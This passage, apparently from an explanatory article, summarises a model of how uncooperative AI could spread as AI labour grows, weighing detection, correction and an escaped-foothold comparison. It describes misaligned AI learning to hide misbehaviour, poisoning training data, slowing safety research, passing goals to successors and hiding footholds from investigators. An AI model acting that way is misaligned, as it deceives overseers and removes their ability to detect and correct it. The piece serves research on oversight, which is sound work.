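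Johnston also ran the model many times with different estimates, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. When he let leakage and reproduction fluctuate over time, that proportion fell to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations. Fluctuations can do lasting damage when they briefly favour uncooperative AI, but add little safety when they briefly favour cooperative AI.

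### How soon the share crosses the line

If AI labour doubles every five months, it equals human labour after about a year. On the central path, the uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after that and doesn't reach 20% for more than five years.

Many of the other runs deteriorate faster. Among those that end above 20%, half cross that level within about 1.4 years of parity between AI and human labour. The fastest quarter cross it within five months, and the slowest quarter take more than three years.

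Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. If the observed rate at parity is no higher than today's, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But every good run has a bad counterpart whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so a clean record can't prove that development is safe.

A sudden failure may be easier to see than a gradual one. Johnston modelled the misaligned system in *AI 2027* by raising leakage to 90%. Observed misbehaviour rose noticeably, because the new uncooperative AI needed time to learn to hide. Recovery was much harder than detection, since developers had to become 30 times as productive at both monitoring and fixing to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%.

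### An insider instead of an escapee

None of this requires an AI to steal its own weights or rent a server. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how a misaligned AI doing research inside a company could pass on its goals by poisoning training data or slowing safety research. Each successor could then be both misaligned and more capable than the last.

Uncooperative AI might also reproduce more effectively than Johnston assumes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens after humans stop controlling which AI systems multiply. If self-directed systems have even a small reproductive advantage, the aligned share shrinks, and it shrinks faster with more AI generations per human generation. In the model, people can preserve alignment only by continuing to offer benefits that help aligned systems multiply.

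If the AIs supplying a quarter of the majority's labour refused to help against an escaped system, *A* would fall by a quarter and defenders would lose less than two weeks of the 13.8 months. If those AIs hid the foothold from investigators, each month of delay this added would shorten the defenders' time by a full month.

### Weaknesses that Johnston admits

Johnston writes in a companion essay, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, that he puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions. His main worry is that the results are very sensitive to leakage and reproduction, which are both poorly known. He also treats all observed misbehaviour as if it could propagate itself, although he thinks almost none can today. EleutherAI's illustrated summary, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, calls the effect of misbehaviour gaining that ability the most important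 thing to understand.

The model keeps leakage, reproduction and the speed of fixing constant, and assumes developers never "correct" cooperative work by mistake. It leaves out policy changes in response to bad news and direct attacks by uncooperative AI on the cooperative majority. Such attacks would matter more as the two sides became closer in size. For these reasons Johnston considers the model unreliable once the uncooperative share is high, so the settling point of 25% means little more than "well above 10%".

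Developers in the model never run out of capacity either. They fix the same fraction of the misbehaviour they cover, however much there is. By the model's equations, the work they correct rises from about 2% of all new output to about 6%, while output grows enormously. If their capacity grew more slowly than the work they had to correct, they would face the same kind of tipping point as contact tracers with too many cases.

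A reader of the companion essay pointed out that if detectors become more sensitive but also produce more false alarms, a rising count may not mean that misbehaviour has increased. Developers would also have to track the false-alarm rate.

### Where the two models agree

In both models, how fast the misaligned side reproduces matters more than how large it is at the start. Halving an escaped foothold's growth rate roughly doubles the time available, and in Johnston's model a rise of only 3% to 4% in relative reproduction takes the misaligned side from 25% to dominance. Both models imply that quick correction achieves little without good detection. Investigators can't remove a foothold they haven't found, and in Johnston's model, fixing known problems faster can't bring the misaligned side below about 8%.

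The effect of extra effort differs between the models. Tripling the effort against an escaped foothold extends the deadline for responding by only 1.6 doubling times, because removal has a fixed capacity and the foothold keeps growing until defenders start. Tripling the monitoring effort in Johnston's model cuts the long-run share from 25% to about 10%, because developers monitor continuously and make more corrections when their monitoring covers more misbehaviour. The same effort may therefore achieve more as routine monitoring than as an emergency response.
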